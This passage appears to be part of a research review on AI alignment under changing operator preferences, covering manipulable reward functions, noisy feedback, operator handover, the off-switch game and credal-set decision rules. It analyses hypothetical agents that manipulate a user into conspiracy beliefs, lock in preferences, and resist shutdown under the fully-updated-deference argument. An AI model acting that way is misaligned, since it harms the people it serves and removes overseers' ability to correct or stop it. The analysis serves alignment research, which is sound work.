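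In all these tests, the sets are wide because the system has seen too few similar cases, so more data would narrow them. If the evidence in the blood-cell example were equivalent to 10,000 images, the range would be about 89 to 91 per cent. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe this as learning that reduces ambiguity to risk. They also suggest that an agent could fall back on a default, such as stopping, when its set is too large. That is sensible if the set will narrow, but an agent whose set stays too large might stop permanently.

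Lasting ambiguity has a different cause, which these predictors don't detect. Suppose a new disease leaves infected cells looking healthy. The images still resemble earlier ones, so the sets stay narrow and the predictor is confidently wrong. A designer could keep the sets wide by discounting old examples. With one similar image a day and the same 5 per cent discount as in the earlier volatility example, the range stays at about 70 to 99 per cent. But the discount rate then determines the width, and past data can't show how soon the next disease will make the old examples obsolete.

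### Preferences that the agent can change

An AI assistant can alter what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. At each step the world is in a state s and the person is in a condition θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action a affects both, with transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The same event can therefore be good by the person's present standards and bad by their later ones.

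In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He rates being shown them at −100 at first, but they turn him into a believer who rates it at +100. An agent that adds up his ratings as they come in, as many recommender systems do, loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. But if he starts as a believer, under the same rule the agent should keep him a believer, and win him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the agent on his latest preferences might not help, because a believer will again say that he wants conspiracy theories.

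They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can't improve on that path, and may still steer |
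| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI leaves their path unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

The last objective resembles Bewley's unanimity rule with inertia. A policy qualifies only if, under every θ, its expected reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing. The agent then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy improves on for every θ. This objective uses a set of reward functions where Bewley uses a set of probability distributions, so some policies can't be ranked because tastes differ rather than beliefs. Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy theories, so only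 inaction qualifies in his case.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions change people, so the problem they describe would remain even with that knowledge. An agent that lacks it can't work out what a person would have become without the agent's influence, which the natural-shifts and constrained objectives require. They suggest that the same model could describe a group whose combined values change over time.

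### Telling a change of mind from noise

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score highly. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this retraining changes the language model's objective and creates a feedback loop between the language model and its evaluator.

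One simple way to handle drift is to give recent comparisons more weight, as the drifting-level filter does. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) finds that a method designed for drift performs better than a standard one that ignores the age of the data. But the researchers created the drift in their synthetic tests, so they knew that recent comparisons were better evidence. When a real person gives a different answer, they may have changed their mind or made a mistake.

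*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes that people who rate an agent while it learns raise their standards, rewarding it for trying at first and later only for succeeding. In two of three games, the same person clearly gave very different ratings to similar stretches of behaviour. Rising standards could explain this, but careless rating would produce much the same pattern.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The 404 people they analysed completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when many considerations conflicted.

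Keswani and colleagues also trained a small model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both varied than for people who were stable in both. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group got worse as more time passed after training.

Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Their choices alone don't show whether they were tired, in which case an AI should ignore the change, or had worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the change.

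Even when questions are repeated, random errors can look like a change of mind. Suppose people never change their views but give the wrong answer at random 10 per cent of the time. If they answer six comparisons twice in each of five sessions, 26 per cent of them would get the same comparison wrong both times in at least one session, and may seem to have changed their minds.

### A new operator

When someone new takes over an agent, its operator's preferences may jump instead of drifting. Researchers have written very little about this case. In the closest recent test, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026, *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*) replaced simulated users' preferences all at once. Their agents keep written notes about each user. Some can ask a question before acting, some receive corrections after mistakes, and some do both. The table shows how often the agents succeeded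 after learning the original preferences, and again after a further period learning the new ones.

| Agent | Household tasks, original | Household tasks, new | Shopping, original | Shopping, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

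In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up performing worse than an agent with no notes. Its notes made it confident, so it rarely asked and kept acting on outdated preferences. This failure isn't inevitable, since the same agent improved in the shopping task, though it still performed much worse than the agents that received corrections.

Liang and colleagues also prove that if an agent is always confident and never receives corrections, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If it updates after the first mistake following each change, it makes at most about one mistake per change. This limit assumes that one correction gives the agent all the information it needs, which is more realistic when a person's favourite drink changes than when a company's priorities do.

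A Bayesian would say that the confident agent had a bad prior. If it had assumed a 2 per cent chance of a new operator before each task, after 35 tasks without feedback it would have put the chance of a change at about half and had reason to ask. But few agents see enough handovers to learn how often operators change or what new ones tend to want. An agent that has served six operators is in the same position as one with a record of six regimes. The seventh operator could easily be more extreme than any of the first six, for example in tolerance for risk.

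If an organisation announces each change of operator, the agent knows when to become less certain about its operator's preferences. The agent must also be able to tell a new operator from an intruder, whose preferences it shouldn't learn at all. Data about preferences can't settle that, because it depends on who has the authority to give instructions.

### Why an uncertain agent asks

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse when an agent has a reason to let a person decide. A robot can carry out an act, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a human choose whether to switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know the act's utility, U. Being off has utility 0. If the human knows U and chooses rationally, proposing the act is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the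 robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that this result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve the human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a badly designed agent to ask.

A worked example, constructed here from the robot's problem, shows how large the incentive is. Suppose the agent's belief about U is normal, with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. Without asking, it gets the larger of m and 0. If it asks and the operator answers correctly, it gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The gain from asking is the difference between the two expected values:

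gain = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. If m is 0.3 and s is 1, the gain is 0.27. Suppose the operator's preferences never change and the agent gets feedback on the act with a noise variance of 1. If its mean stays at 0.3, the gain falls to 0.025 after ten observations and to 0.00004 after a hundred. When s is zero, so is the gain. An agent that has to pay 0.01 for each question would therefore stop asking.

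An article on the web forum LessWrong, *updated deference*, describes the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure of its true goal may accept shutdown because people know something it doesn't. But it may do better by studying people until it has learned all it can, after which it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can act on its better knowledge later.

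Drift weakens this argument. If the preference takes a random step with variance 0.01 before each observation, the spread settles at about 0.32, the square root of the steady-state variance found earlier. At m = 0.3, the gain from asking then stays at about 0.03 however long the agent learns. If each question subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff, the agent keeps asking whenever its estimate is between about −0.47 and 0.47. An agent with ordinary Bayesian uncertainty about a moving preference can therefore keep asking without a credal set.

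The LessWrong article also considers uncertainty that no observation could resolve. The AI would average over it and act on the result, so it would have no reason to defer. Past data also don't resolve lasting ambiguity about change, but the operator's answer today can still reveal what the operator wants today, and the gain from asking depends only on that.

When preferences drift, the agent keeps needing new information, but it doesn't necessarily have a reason to accept the operator's authority. If the agent could watch the operator closely enough to cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.01, the spread would settle at 0.13 and the gain from asking would drop to about 0.0004, even with preferences drifting as fast as before. The agent could then track those preferences without ever handing over control.

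Mistakes by the operator also matter if the answer is binding. In the drifting case, if the operator is equally likely to be wrong whatever the stakes, and is wrong more than about 8 per cent of the time, the agent does better to act without asking, even if asking carries no penalty. People in the kidney study were inconsistent about that often or more, but mostly on hard comparisons, where a wrong answer may do little harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this milder kind of error and find that the robot still defers if it is uncertain enough compared with how error-prone the human is.

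### What a credal set adds to asking

Suppose the agent also guards against pushes to the operator's preferences that follow no law. In the earlier model of pushes, a limit of 0.038 per period produces a lasting range of 0.4 on either side of the estimate. The agent's mean for U could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, with the same spread of 0.32 around each possible mean.

Under maxmin, the worst case for every option is a mean of −0.1, so the agent wouldn't act on its own. Asking is worth 0.084, almost three times as much as with a single mean of 0.3. But more ambiguity doesn't always lead to more asking. If the range were −0.7 to 1.3, the worst-case mean would be −0.7, and asking would be worth only 0.0016. The agent would do nothing rather than give up 0.01 to ask, because in its worst case the operator would almost certainly refuse.

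In the extreme case, the agent has no probabilities and knows only that U is between −0.3 and 0.9. The worst outcome of asking is a refusal, which leaves the agent no better off than doing nothing, so it won't give up any utility to ask. Epstein and Ji's maxmin agent refuses to sample from an ambiguous urn for a similar reason. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret would give up a little utility to ask, since doing nothing could miss a gain of 0.9 and acting could lose 0.3.

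Under the unanimity rule, asking a question is easy to justify when it carries no penalty, because an informed choice is at least as good as an uninformed one under every distribution. If asking carries a penalty of 0.01 and the mean is between −0.1 and 0.7, asking still beats doing nothing under every distribution. But the rule doesn't rank asking against acting without asking, because asking is clearly better if the mean is −0.1 and worse if it is 0.7, where the answer is worth only 0.0016.

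Under Bewley's inertia assumption, an agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every distribution in its credal set. An agent whose default is to do nothing will ask, because asking is better than doing nothing under all of them, but an agent that already performs the act every day will continue without asking. The designer's choice of default can therefore matter more than the width of the credal set. This is a reason to make inaction or asking the default for an agent that may have a new operator, rather than the previous operator's routine.

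Operators may also be unable to rank the options themselves. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) allow the human to have several utility functions and to reply with a set of acceptable options. One rule for forming this set keeps an option unless another beats it on every utility function. A stricter rule keeps an option only if it is best on at least one function. If two functions give three options scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the first rule keeps all three and the second drops the third. Under either rule, the agent must still choose among the remaining options, so asking is worth less than the formula suggests.

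Robust bandits and infra-Bayesian agents don't remove this difficulty, because the versions described earlier allow for outcomes that follow no law but assume the reward for each outcome is known.

### How asking can go wrong

An agent that tracks people's preferences may find it easier to change them. In the drifting example, if each question subtracts 0.01, the Bayesian agent expects 0.32 from asking about the act. Fixing the act's value permanently at 0.3 would give it only 0.30, so it has no reason to freeze preferences at that level, although it would gain by steering them higher. The maxmin agent with a range of −0.1 to 0.7 counts on only 0.074 from asking, so freezing preferences at 0.3 would look like a large improvement. Caution about what people may come to want can therefore give an agent a motive to lock preferences in. Designers would have to restrict the agent's influence on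 preferences separately, and Carroll and colleagues' comparison shows how hard it is to do that without also ruling out useful help.

The maxmin agent may also ask too often. If the act is worth 0.3 every day, the agent still asks every day, which lowers its payoff even though the answer is always yes. A Bayesian agent that was unsure how fast preferences drift would learn that they were stable and ask less. Questions also take up people's time and attention, and if the kidney study's participants simplified their reasoning because they were tired, an agent that asks constantly may get worse answers.

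The opposite danger is that the agent treats real information as noise. The drifting-level agent gives each new observation a weight of about 0.095. If it expects an act to be worth 0.3 and the operator suddenly rates it at −2, its estimate falls only to 0.08, so an agent acting on that estimate would still go ahead. An agent whose prior allows for jumps would lower its estimate further in response to the objection, but it would also react more strongly if the operator had merely pressed the wrong button.
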